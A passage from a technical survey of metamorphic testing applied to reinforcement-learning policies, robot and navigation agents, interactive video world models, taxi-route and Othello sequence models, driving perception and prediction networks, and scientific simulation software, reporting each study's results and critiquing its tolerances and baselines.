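A policy may have learned what to do in one situation but not in a symmetric one. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, look for such gaps by extracting rules from the policy's own behaviour. In Pac-Man, one rule was not to go north if there is a wall to the north. They rotate the rule to cover the other three directions, force the policy to obey all four versions, and check whether its average reward rises. If it does, the policy had probably not learned the rule for every direction. A false relation does little harm here, because a rule that doesn't suit the game is unlikely to raise the reward.

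In six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the rotated sets of rules significantly raised the reward, compared with at most 4% of random rules. Results were mixed in five driving tasks, where the relations swapped left and right or applied a rule about one car to the others. Between 5% and 16% of these sets helped, but random rules did better in three of the tasks. At the significance level used, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 5%, so a rate of 5% is not evidence of a weakness.

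Combining the helpful symmetry rules raised the average reward in the largest Pac-Man level from 1,591 to 2,014. Training the original policy for twice as long left the average at 1,552.

The agents in this experiment choose the action with the highest estimated value. If those estimates were the optimal values, no rule forcing certain actions could raise an agent's expected reward, leaving discounting aside. A higher reward is therefore evidence that some estimates are wrong. It doesn't show how large the errors are, and a forced action may also help by leading to states that the rest of the policy handles better.

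### Detours in simulated homes

Wu and colleagues looked for inefficient routes rather than failures. They tested four planners that search simulated homes for objects, with 200 source cases and 200 follow-up cases for each relation and planner. They counted a violation when the agent reached the object in both the source and follow-up cases but needed fewer steps after a change that should not have helped. They used the detour and field-of-view relations described earlier, and also tested replacing one action halfway along the route with a very different one and changing the lighting or the furniture's materials.

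On average, 31.9% of the tests found a violation. The rate was 33.6% for detours, 20.3% for replaced actions, 36.9% for a narrower view and 37.0% for new lighting or materials. In one case, an agent took 149 steps to find a bed in a bright room and 44 steps when the light was dimmer.

The violation rate for lighting and materials is weaker evidence of inefficient routes than it appears. Wu and colleagues allow no tolerance, so a route that is even one step shorter in the changed scene counts as a violation. If such changes made routes longer or shorter at random, the changed scene would produce the shorter route in almost half of all pairs, even with every route close to the best one. The rate therefore reflects how much an agent's routes vary more than how inefficient they are. The size of the savings is better evidence of inefficiency, and the largest category was usually savings of more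 than 20%.

The planners learned by imitating shortest paths, so they produce no value estimates to compare. Wu and colleagues attribute the bed case to perception, because the bed stood out better in dim light. But poor recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because one planner received the true locations of visible objects from the simulator and still had the highest average violation rate of the four, at 37.0%. Its violations more likely come from how it decides where to look next, but step counts cannot confirm this.

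### Robots that follow instructions

Some newer robots use a single model to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on simulated robot arms. Three of their relations require the arm to follow nearly the same path after a change such as replacing "pick" with "grab", slightly altering the lighting, or adding an object to the table. The other two require the path to change when the instruction says not to pick up the object or when the object has moved.

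The researchers began with 1,864 runs in which the robot had completed its task, and made five follow-up cases from each, 9,320 in all. They compared paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, both free to change speed but not to turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let them both finish.

With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, 77% of the pairs were violations, compared with 48% at 20 centimetres and 25% at 30 centimetres. These overall rates are a poor measure of the robots, because Valle and colleagues set the tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of distances they had already observed. If a tester sets the tolerance at the median distance, about half of the pairs will exceed it however good the robot is.

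Of the relations tested, adding an object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the loosest tolerance. But the new object stood only 10 centimetres from the target, and a robot might have good reason to approach differently when something is that close to its gripper. This relation may therefore produce more false alarms than the others.

At the same tolerance, 882 of the 2,300 violations came from runs that passed the usual check of whether the robot had completed its task. Two experts watched videos of a sample of failures and found that the metamorphic tests had detected many collisions, unsteady movements and needlessly long paths, which a check of the final result often misses. Other violations may be harmless, since a robot can pick up an apple from either side.

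Testers who care only about the result can compare final states instead. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does this for language-model agents that carry out office tasks. Given two equivalent descriptions of a task, the agent may take different steps as long as it books the same meeting. Such a test raises fewer false alarms about harmless variation, but it would miss a robot arm that hits a cup on its way to the apple.

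Neither comparison shows what the agent predicted. For a robot with a world model, a tester could compare the robot's path with and without an extra object well out of the arm's reach, and also compare the model's predictions for one fixed sequence of movements. If the predicted motion of the arm and the apple changes, the error is in the model. If it stays the same but the robot takes a different path, the cause is more likely to be in the values, the search or the policy.

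## What have they found in video and language models used as world models?

An interactive video model starts from a single image. When the user presses a key to walk or turn, the model predicts and draws what the user would see next. It has to invent most of the scene, such as the other side of a street when the first image shows only one side, so a tester has no correct video to compare with. But once the model has drawn the other side, that side should look the same after the user turns away and back.

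### Return trips

A return-trip test turns this requirement into a metamorphic relation. The tester issues some commands, then issues their opposites in reverse order, and compares the final view with the first. This is the relation F(F(s, a), a⁻¹) = s from the section on dynamics models, applied to a longer route. The route passes each place on the way out and again on the way back, so one video gives many pairs of frames to compare. As before, the relation holds only if nothing else in the scene moves.

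The simplest way to pair the frames is by time. *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this for 200 looped routes. In a 100-frame video, it would compare the 10th frame with the 91st and the 20th with the 81st. Across 14 models, the similarity of the paired frames ranged from 0.31 for MotionCtrl to 0.91 for AC3D, where 1 is a perfect match. A camera that never moved would also produce a perfect match, so a high score alone doesn't show memory of earlier places. AC3D and RealCam-I2V, two of the four best models on this measure, were among the three worst at following movement commands, so their high scores are weak evidence of such memory.

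Pairing frames by time also goes wrong if a model moves faster on the way out than on the way back. *WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs frames at which the image has shifted by the same total amount on each leg. It skips stretches in which the model moved the wrong way, hardly responded, or moved much further on one leg than on the other. The researchers tested ten models on 500 combinations of image and route, some of them round trips. In realistic first-person scenes, AlayaWorld scored 93.4 out of 100 for revisited places, just ahead of NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0 with 93.3, and Matrix-Game 2.0 came last with 72.2. AlayaWorld comes from the researchers' own laboratory, Alaya Lab. However, when forty people compared pairs of videos whose scores differed by more than 10 points, any preference they had agreed with the score 93% of the time.

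A camera that travels equally far out and back can still end up in the wrong place if it drifts sideways. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, argue that comparing pairs of frames therefore confuses bad steering with forgetting. Their method finds the moment when the model actually turned back, builds a cloud of 3D points from each half of the video, and aligns the two clouds. The score is the spacing of points within one cloud divided by the distance between the clouds. Suppose the outbound cloud is split randomly in two, and points in one half are on average 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the other. If the nearest point in the return cloud is on average 4 centimetres away, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. They calculate the score in both directions, because a house that vanishes on the way back lowers one score and a house that appears lowers the other.

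Among 12 models, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 had the best first-person memory score, 72.1 out of 100, and Yume 1.5 had the worst, 33.1. Memory scores were much lower on longer videos. Tencent's HY-World 1.5 scored 77.2 on videos of up to 15 seconds and 38.1 on videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while Genie 3 scored 80.1 and 61.8. A model could follow commands well and still have poor memory, as LingBot-World did, with scores of 90.8 for following commands and 43.9 for memory.

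The table gives scores out of 100 for the three models that were run on all three tests. The *WorldMark* scores are for realistic first-person scenes, and the *WorldRoamBench* scores are for first-person scenes.

| Model | Fang and colleagues: frames paired by time | Xu, Lin and colleagues: frames paired by motion | Xu, Sui and colleagues: 3D points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-World 1.5 | 85 | 88 | 62 |
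| Yume 1.5 | 53 | 81 | 33 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 33 | 72 | 45 |

The columns use different scales and routes, so only the order within a column is meaningful. HY-World 1.5 ranks first in each, but the order of Yume 1.5 and Matrix-Game 2.0 differs between columns. Whether one model seems to remember better than another may therefore depend on how the tester compares the two legs.

### When opposite commands do not cancel

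All three tests rely on opposite commands cancelling out. Suppose a model moves the camera 10 centimetres for each "forward" and 8 for each "backward". After ten of each, the camera is 20 centimetres ahead of where it started, so even a model with a perfect memory will draw a different view. In *StrideWorld*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to return trips and propose a test that doesn't need opposite commands to cancel.

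They first measure a model's *stride* for each command, which is the average camera movement per step over the first four steps. They then use the strides to predict where a longer route should end. If U_a is the stride for command a, including any turn, the predicted position and heading after commands a₁ to aₙ are

U_a₁ · U_a₂ · … · U_aₙ,

where each movement starts from the position and heading that the previous one produced. A model with short steps passes if its steps stay short. To find the camera, they start from images in which they know the distance to every visible surface, track points on those surfaces through the video, and work out which camera position fits.

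The stride test uses the measured strides as its reference. Other tests rescale either the camera's path or the commanded path to fit the other before comparing them, which can hide a change of pace. Wang, Nie and colleagues showed this on rendered videos in which the pace grew by half. With both tests set to raise false alarms on 5% of correct videos, the stride test caught 94% of the faulty ones and a test with a fitted scale caught 43%.

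They tested 15 openly available models on 54,600 videos but ranked only 14, because one moved too little at first for its stride to be measured reliably. Twelve of the 14 kept a fairly steady pace when the user held down one key for 16 steps. Mixed routes of 8 to 14 steps were much harder. HY-World 2.0 ended within one stride of the predicted position and heading on 84% of routes and Lyra 2.0 on 76%, but no other model did so on more than 43%. HY-World 1.5, the best of the three models in the table above, did so on 4%, and on 54% of its routes the camera stalled for at least one step. A stall on one leg of a return trip would shift the final view regardless of the model's memory.

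These stalls seem to depend largely on training. Wang, Nie and colleagues trained the slower base version of HY-World 1.5 further on just 112 rendered clips with exact camera movements, and the share of its routes with a stall fell from 72% to 11%.

Their evidence that opposite commands fail to cancel is more mixed. They compared pairs of routes that differ only in a detour, with one adding a step left and a step right and the other a step forward and a step back. If opposite commands cancel, both routes end in the same place. For 14 of the 15 models, the strides predicted a clear gap between the two endpoints in 56% to 94% of these pairs. But when they scored the videos, 13 models did better when the scoring assumed exact cancellation than when it used the predicted gap. For LingBot-World v2, the difference was 22.6 points out of 100. The strides come from separate runs that each start from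 the initial image, and a model may behave differently when it reverses along a path it has just drawn. The objection is right in principle, but the strides probably exaggerate how far a real return trip goes wrong.

Another relation avoids the problem because no command has to undo another. If the camera doesn't turn, two steps forward and then one to the right should end in the same place as one to the right and then two forward, however long the steps are. The median gap between the two endpoints was a tenth of a stride for HY-World 2.0 and almost five strides for DreamX-World. In four models, the gap was two to three times as large as variation between repeated runs would explain.

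A third possible cause of a failed return is that the scene changes shape while still in view. Wang, Nie and colleagues checked for this against the known distances in the starting image. Their check is not a metamorphic test, because it needs correct answers. Tracked points strayed 1.6 to 7.3 times as far from their proper places as they did in renderings of a rigid scene. For Lyra 2.0, the excess came mostly from one fixed error in estimated depth. Lyra 2.0 keeps a 3D record of what it has already drawn, which probably also helps it on return trips.

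Shape changes also affect the camera measurement. At the level seen in generated videos, they altered 8% to 20% of the verdicts on whether a route ended within one stride, but left the ranking of the models the same. The stride test also cannot replace return trips as a test of whether a model remembers what has gone off screen, because its routes are short enough to keep the starting surfaces in view.

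### Measuring physics in a video

A tester who sees a ball in a video fall 200 pixels in 12 frames cannot calculate its acceleration without knowing how many pixels make a metre and how much time passes between frames. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing ratios in which the unknown scales cancel. Its 40 tasks range from collisions and pendulums to melting ice and soap bubbles, and each gives a model a first image and a written description of the experiment.

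One task shows two pendulums of equal length with weights of different mass. They should swing with the same period when released together from the same small angle. If the heavy one takes 50 frames per swing and the light one takes 40, the ratio of their periods is 1.25 instead of 1, an error of 0.25 whatever the frame rate. A model that makes both pendulums swing at half the proper speed still passes, because the ratio is still 1.

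Both pendulums appear in the same video, so by the definition in the first section this is a rule for a single output, even though it compares two predictions. A tester could make it a true metamorphic test by generating one video for each mass, but the time between frames might then differ between the videos and would no longer cancel. Putting both pendulums in one scene avoids this problem but lets the model copy one pendulum's motion from the other.

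Another task needs only one object. For a ball thrown at speed v and angle θ over level ground, without air resistance, the maximum height H and the range R are

H = v² sin²θ / 2g and R = 2v² sinθ cosθ / g, so H/R = tanθ / 4.

At 45 degrees, the ratio of an arc's height to its length is 1/4. The speed, the strength of gravity and the size of a pixel all cancel out, so an arc 80 pixels high should be 320 pixels long.

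This cancellation only helps if the ball is thrown at the requested angle and seen from the side. If the model throws the ball at 50 degrees, the correct ratio is about 0.30, so a throw may be consistent with gravity and still fail the test because the model didn't follow the instruction. If the ball's path is angled 30 degrees towards the camera, the range looks about 13% shorter than it is and the ratio rises to 0.29. Gao and colleagues ask for a direct side view in their prompts, but the video model may not provide one.

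Eight models ran four times on each task, which produced 1,280 videos. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89, and CogVideoX1.5 came last with 18.81. On the pendulum task, Seedance scored 80 and LingBot-Video scored 19. No model scored above 39 on the throw task.

A score of 57.76 combines a video rating with physical measurements, so it is not the percentage of laws the model obeyed. A vision-language model first rates from 0 to 100 whether the video is continuous and shows the required event. This rating makes up 15% of the score, and the physical measurements make up the other 85%. If the rating is below 80, the physical part counts as zero. Only 57% of the videos for the ten hardest tasks reached 80, so many low scores on those tasks come from videos that did not show a usable experiment.

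The measurements can fail too. The software that tracks points on a moving object and outlines its shape can lose a ball that fades, jumps or turns into something else. If it misses one swing of a pendulum, it measures that period as twice as long. When the software can't make a measurement, that measurement usually scores zero. Gao and colleagues stress that such a zero doesn't establish a violation of physics, but it lowers the average just as a violation does.

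To check the software, they drew 480 simple animations that obey the laws. These averaged 97.5 for physics, so the measurements work when the picture is clean. On generated videos, the exam's verdict on which of two videos was more physically realistic, or whether they tied, matched a human rater's in 52% of 917 comparisons. Direct judgments by a vision-language model matched in 43%. Two human ratings of the same pairs matched in only 57%, so human ratings are not a firm standard either.

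The tasks also differ in how much error they forgive. Most measurements turn an error e into a score by

1 / (1 + |e|/a),

where a is the error that halves the score. For the two pendulum periods, a is 0.10, so a difference of 10% costs half the points. For water settling in a U-shaped tube, a is at least the full height of the picture. Two water levels that differ by a tenth of that height still score 0.91 or more. All eight models scored above 93 on the water task, and part of this success may be due to the generous scale. The results are better for comparing models on one task than for deciding which laws the models have learned.

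### Histories that lead to the same state

A tester can also apply the same-state test described earlier to models that predict text or moves, which produce no picture to measure. The test compares the continuations a model allows after two histories. In their main example, Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan taxi journeys into lists of compass directions, such as "east, north", with the start and destination at the front, and trained models to predict the next direction. The state here is the current junction together with the destination.

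They trained one model on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. The score for the same-state test is close to a pass rate, because each pair of histories scores either 1 or 0. The last two columns show how often each model produced a valid route to the destination, first without interference and then with a 10% chance at each step that a random legal turn replaced the model's choice.

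| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same-state test | Valid route, no detours | Valid route, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest after random changes | about 100% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Checking one turn at a time would have suggested that all three models had learned the city's layout. The same-state test revealed large differences between them. The model that did best on it also handled detours best, but three models are too few to establish a link. The random walks also contain many more odd routes, and training on those could help a model handle detours whether or not it has a consistent map.

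The test is also strict. With a threshold of 1%, a model fails if it gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other, so some failures could be tiny differences. To check whether the errors were just random slips, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the random-walk model. The map contained streets with impossible directions, some of which would have to pass over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the model's error rate, and reconstructed a map from those routes. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random slips do not explain the model's errors.

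Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games usually treated two openings that led to the same board as different, while a model trained on artificial games usually treated them as the same. Both models had scored about equally on earlier tests, which checked the next move or tried to read the board from the model's internal state. When the models were forced off their chosen moves, the championship model soon made illegal moves, while the other made almost none.

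Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. The state is the set of arrangements that the clues so far allow. Two differently worded sets of clues can allow the same arrangements, and the model should then accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but it passed this same-state test only 21% of the time. According to the paper's table, the best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, passed 53% of the time, but the paper's text puts the highest rate at no more than 40%.

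These eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the pass rates belong to the history of the subject. A similar weakness appeared in 2026 in the study of missing transitions described earlier, *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*

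## What does the record in autonomous driving show?

Metamorphic tests of learned driving software go back to 2017. Researchers first tested networks that turn camera images directly into a steering angle without predicting what happens next. They have since tested obstacle detectors, predictors of where pedestrians will walk and, in 2026, driving world models.

### Steering in rain and fog

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool that alters a camera image and checks whether a network still steers in about the same direction. It blurs, brightens, shifts or slightly rotates the image, or adds rain or fog. They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition.

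A car can safely steer at slightly different angles, so the test needs a tolerance, and Tian and colleagues based it on each network's own errors. If θ̂ is the human-labelled angle for the original image and θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, the rule is

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE.

Here MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and the tester chooses λ. Rambo's MSE was 0.05 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so at λ = 5 it may deviate by √(5 × 0.05) = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. Epoch was less accurate, with an MSE of 0.10, yet its test is easier because it may deviate by 17.7 degrees.

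The rule isn't strictly a metamorphic relation because it compares the new angle with a human label. A network that was wrong on the original image can break the rule even if the alteration doesn't change its output.

The table shows how many erroneous behaviours DeepTest reported across the three networks. The "combined" images come from a search that stacks alterations to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible.

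| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Tian and colleagues checked by hand only the 6,339 reports at λ = 5, and judged 130 of them (2%) to be false alarms. The share was 0.8% for fog and 8% for simple changes. The number of false alarms among the 39,690 reports at λ = 1 is unknown.

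The count for simple changes also depends on a filter. A large rotation can change the correct steering angle, so DeepTest dropped any kind of change that raised or lowered a network's overall error by more than a set amount (0.03 in the table). But a network's error also rises when it handles a harmless change badly, so the filter may have removed some of the worst faults.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's pictures looked unreal. Its rain, for example, was lines drawn over a dry scene. If a picture looks unreal, a tester can't tell whether the network or the picture caused a failure. Zhang's team trained an image generator on YouTube footage of heavy snow and rain and used it to convert sunny driving scenes. They then compared each network's steering angles for the original and converted scenes, without human labels.

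In snow, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, a network called Autumn had 11,635 violations, Chauffeur had 4,839 and Rwightman had 334. With a tolerance of 40 degrees, the counts were 10,239, 653 and 14. If the correct steering angle is the same in both kinds of weather, each violation at the 40-degree tolerance means that at least one of the network's two predicted angles was off by more than 20 degrees.

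Autumn's count in rain was 5,279 at every tolerance from 10 to 40 degrees, which looks more like one general breakdown than thousands of separate mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn did badly because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. The generated weather may also be a cause. Autumn calculates how the image moves between frames before it steers, but DeepRoad converts each frame separately. If the rain differs between frames, Autumn receives motion that no real camera would record.

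### Laser points outside the road

In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) tested the obstacle detector in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The detector receives a cloud of points from a laser scanner. It discards the points outside a *region of interest* (the roads and junctions on a detailed map) and searches the rest for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A few extra points outside the region, from insects or sensor noise, should therefore not make an obstacle inside it disappear.

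They added random points to 1,000 recorded frames at a time and counted a violation if the detector then found fewer obstacles.

| Points added | Violations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame usually has more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1% of the total. In one case, adding ten points made the system miss a pedestrian. Baidu's engineers confirmed the error.

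This evidence is stronger than the steering results, because the relation follows from Baidu's description of the software and the test involves no image editing. The rates may be too low, because Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles. A frame in which one car vanished and a false one appeared would pass.

### Where pedestrians will walk

A car's planner needs predictions of how other people will move. The software that makes them resembles a dynamics model, since it maps past positions to future ones. When Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues wrote *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024), they knew of no earlier metamorphic tests of such software. They tested a network called YNet on drone recordings of pedestrians at Stanford University. YNet receives a person's recent positions and a map that labels each area by type, and returns 20 possible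 paths.

Spieker and colleagues made two kinds of change. The first mirrors the labelled map and the person's track together, and the predicted paths must then be mirrored too. They mirrored the map rather than the photograph, in which the word "SLOW" painted on a road would have come out backwards. The second changes the factor by which the program shrinks the image before processing it, from 0.25 to 0.2 or 0.3. The predicted paths must stay the same once they are scaled back to the original size.

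Because YNet's paths are random samples, the test measures their ordinary variation and asks whether the change adds to it:

1. Run YNet eight times on the source case, which gives eight sets of 20 paths.
2. Measure the distance between every two sets, and take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances.
3. Run YNet once on the follow-up case, and mirror or rescale the source sets to match.
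4. Measure the distance D from the follow-up set to each source set. Count a violation if D differs from μ by more than chance would explain at the 5% level, which is roughly two standard deviations.

The distance between two sets of paths is the *Wasserstein distance*. It pairs each path in one set with exactly one path in the other so that the total distance between paired paths is as small as possible.

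The recordings also show where each person actually went, so Spieker and colleagues could check whether the change affected YNet's accuracy. They measured the average error of all 20 paths and the error of the best one, and used the same kind of significance test. The ranges in the table cover the two directions of mirroring.

| Change and forecast length | Relation violated | Average error changed | Best path's error changed |
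|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring, 4.8 seconds | 61–62% | 65% | 26–27% |
| Rescaling, 4.8 seconds | 71% | 76% | 36% |
| Mirroring, 30 seconds | 34% | 37–38% | 39–43% |
| Rescaling, 30 seconds | 44% | 48% | 41% |

All the violation rates are far above the roughly 5% that chance would produce, but they don't measure how far the paths moved. If repeated predictions are 1 metre apart on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a mirrored prediction 1.25 metres away is a violation. With a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, it would pass. This may be why the short forecasts did worse, since their paths have less room to vary. A tolerance in metres would be more useful for a planner that requires a pedestrian's future position to within half a metre.

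The violation rates are close to the rates at which the average error changed, and the two criteria largely agreed on individual cases. The test without labels therefore found much the same problems as a test with labels. In short forecasts, the best path's error changed much less often, so YNet usually still produced one path about as close to the truth as before. But a planner has no way to identify that path among the 20, so the change in the whole set matters more for planning.

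If people on the campus tend to keep to the right, a predictor that has correctly learned this habit may fail the mirroring test, because the mirrored scene shows them keeping to the left. The problem is worse for cars, which must drive on one side by law. Rescaling changes nothing in the scene, so a violation under rescaling is better evidence of a fault, although someone who always runs YNet at its default setting will never encounter that fault.

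The study covers one network and one set of recordings. YNet also doesn't take the car's own plans as an input, so testing it can't show whether a model correctly predicts the effects of actions.

### When the car should react

Snow should make a driver slow down, even though the correct steering angle may stay the same. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests for such reactions. It uses language models to turn 110 traffic rules from Germany and California into metamorphic relations. One relation requires a car approaching an intersection to slow down if the tester adds a red light.

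These relations need preconditions about the car's state. Adding a 50 km/h sign should not make a car travelling at 40 km/h slow down. A green light should make a stationary car set off but should not change the speed of a moving one. AutoMT therefore looks for recordings in which each relation applies.

An image editor makes a follow-up case by adding a red light to one frame, and Vista, a driving world model, generates a short video from the edited frame. Automatic checks rejected 59% of the German follow-up cases and 52% of the Californian ones, mostly because the requested change wasn't visible. The six driving networks broke the relations in 9% to 28% of cases.

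Fifteen licensed drivers then judged 118 of the valid pairs. They considered the network's behaviour reasonable in about a third of the violations, and they objected to many cases that had passed. In one, the network slowed down after a red light was added, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop. Their judgements are not a firm standard, because agreement among them was only fair (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

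The source videos are real and the follow-up videos are generated, so some violations may come from blur or odd movements that Vista introduces. A tester could check this by running the original frame through Vista without adding anything. If the network's speed already changes, the red light isn't the cause. The same control would work for DeepRoad's weather and for any world model that takes images as input.

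In a simulator, testers don't have to edit images because they can put the red light into the simulated street. Liang and colleagues plan to connect AutoMT to CoCoMEGA, a tool that searches for revealing variations of simulated scenes. But a simulated change can also be incomplete. Zhou and Sun describe a drone test in which everything in the scene was rotated except the sun. In some orientations, a shadow then fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing.

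Newer test systems also combine metamorphic relations with other methods. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites DeepRoad as an early example of metamorphic testing and makes metamorphic checks one part of a loop that also generates disturbances and selects the next tests. The networks under test have changed less than the methods. Epoch, for example, is one of the three networks tested with DeepTest and one of the six tested with AutoMT.

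A relation for testing a world model has to concern what happens, not what a driver should do. A car braking from speed v on a level road with friction μ stops after about v²/(2μg). At 15 metres per second, that is 16 metres if μ is 0.7 and 57 metres if snow lowers it to 0.2. A model that predicts the same distance for both would be dangerously wrong, yet it would pass a test that treats weather as irrelevant. The tester should instead require that, for the same braking, the predicted stopping distance is never shorter on snow.

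### Driving world models

*Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Bae and Kim, 2026) reports the most direct test of learned driving dynamics. An *occupancy* model divides the space around the car into blocks, here 40 centimetres wide. It uses the last few observations and a planned path to predict what will fill each block over the next three seconds, as seen from the moving car.

Two planned paths from the same moment give two views of one street. If the tester shifts both predictions into the same coordinates, the buildings and parked cars must coincide. Moving traffic must coincide too, provided that nobody reacts to the car's choice of path. With F̂ for the model, s for the observed history, and Tₐ and T_b for the shifts that belong to paths a and b, the relation is

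Tₐ F̂(s, a) = T_b F̂(s, b).

Bae and Kim scored how well the two predictions agree. For each type of object, they divided the number of blocks that both predictions assign to that type by the number that at least one does, then averaged the results across types. A perfect match scores 100. They scored accuracy the same way, comparing predictions with the recorded future redrawn from the new path's viewpoint. "Familiar" paths resemble those in the training data, and "unfamiliar" paths are further from the training paths than 99% of those paths are from their own neighbours.

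| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Agreement, familiar | Agreement, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I²-World | 34.8 | 23.1 | 69.7 | 34.1 |
| ReCast | 37.8 | 31.1 | 64.7 | 46.3 |
| Nothing moves | 36.2 | 35.9 | – | – |

Both learned models were much less self-consistent, and also less accurate, on unfamiliar paths, which a planner also has to consider. On familiar paths, however, I²-World was more self-consistent than Bae and Kim's own model, ReCast, but less accurate.

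The last row of the table is a non-learned baseline that copies the last observed scene into each new viewpoint, assuming that nothing moves. On unfamiliar paths it was more accurate than both learned models, which suggests that much of their error lies in simple geometry. It would also pass the agreement test almost perfectly, because both of its predictions are copies of the same scene. The test can therefore detect when a model's predicted street shifts with the car's plans, but it can't detect when a model wrongly predicts that traffic will stand still.

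A tester might also compare a prediction for a new path with what the camera recorded on the old one. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show why this can raise false alarms. Suppose another car came out of a side street just after the model's prediction began. It would have come out even if the test car had accelerated, but nothing in the earlier frames reveals it, so even a perfect model might well leave it out.

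Zhang, Cui and colleagues built 186 cases in a simulator, where they could replay the same events while changing the test car's action. On a scale where 0 matches a replay without the event and 1 matches the true outcome, Vista scored 0.38 and another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31. When the researchers copied evidence from the recorded continuation into the new view, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67, so much of the original shortfall came from missing information. Bae and Kim's agreement test avoids this problem by giving both predictions the same history. But if a model samples its futures, a hidden car may appear in one sample and not in the other, so the tester has to compare distributions of predictions.

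Other recent work checks the effects of actions without a metamorphic relation. *CtrlWAM* (2026) uses a separate network to estimate the car's path from a generated video, then compares that estimate with the commanded path. This is a single-output rule, and the estimate adds its own error. *BranchDrive* (2026) simulates the outcomes of several actions from the same situation, so a tester can measure errors directly, to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

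### Telling perception faults from dynamics faults

An error in perception can look like an error in prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) tested five obstacle detectors, including Apollo's, and found that removing two laser points could noticeably reduce detection performance. Detection errors spread to the software that predicts where the obstacles will go. A predictor that receives the wrong position for a cyclist may forecast the wrong path even if its model of how cyclists move is perfect.

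In Bae and Kim's results, ReCast scored 37.4 on the recorded paths when it received the true contents of each block and 17.5 when it received contents estimated from camera images. The same change lowered I²-World's score from 39.7 to 19.0. Both models lost more than half their score even though these tests involved no unfamiliar actions.

A tester can separate perception faults from dynamics faults by making the same change at two points. Mirroring the camera images tests perception and dynamics together, while mirroring the list of detected objects, as Spieker and colleagues did with their map, tests the dynamics alone. If only the first test fails, the fault is probably in perception. Many world models don't produce such a list before predicting, so the tester can instead use the comparison described earlier, which needs no rollout.

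## What does the record in scientific software and learned simulators show?

Scientists often write a simulation because they cannot get the answer any other way, so they have nothing to compare its results with. But they usually know something about the answer, such as a symmetry, a quantity that must not change, or the direction of a trend. Many therefore checked such relations long before anyone trained a world model. *Testing Scientific Software*, a 2018 review, lists uses of these checks from image processing to health care simulations. It also warns that people who look for relations by hand can miss important ones.

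Hiremath and colleagues describe a small ocean-modelling program that calculates the average energy of surface currents from the height of the sea. The currents are proportional to the slope of the surface, and their energy depends on the square of their speed, so reversing the sign of every height must not change the energy. Shifting the whole pattern sideways must not change it either, because the edges of the model ocean join up and whatever moves off the right side reappears on the left. One of their two versions of the program ignores the joined edges. It should pass the sign test, because reversing the heights doesn't change the size of its errors at the edges. The shift test can reveal the error by moving a steep slope from the edge to the middle.

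### Faults in conventional programs

GNLab simulates networks of genes that switch each other on and off. Users give each link a weight from −1 to 1, where 0 means no influence. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2009) derived ten relations for it in *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing*. For example, duplicating a whole network must duplicate its output, and adding a link of weight 0 must change nothing. They tested one pair of cases per relation on each of three networks: a random network, a yeast network with 477 nodes and a network from the bacterium *E. coli* with 1,306 nodes. Nine relations held every time, but the zero-weight relation failed on all three networks.

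The fault was in a formula that turns a weight w into a number K:

K = 2000 − 1950|w|.

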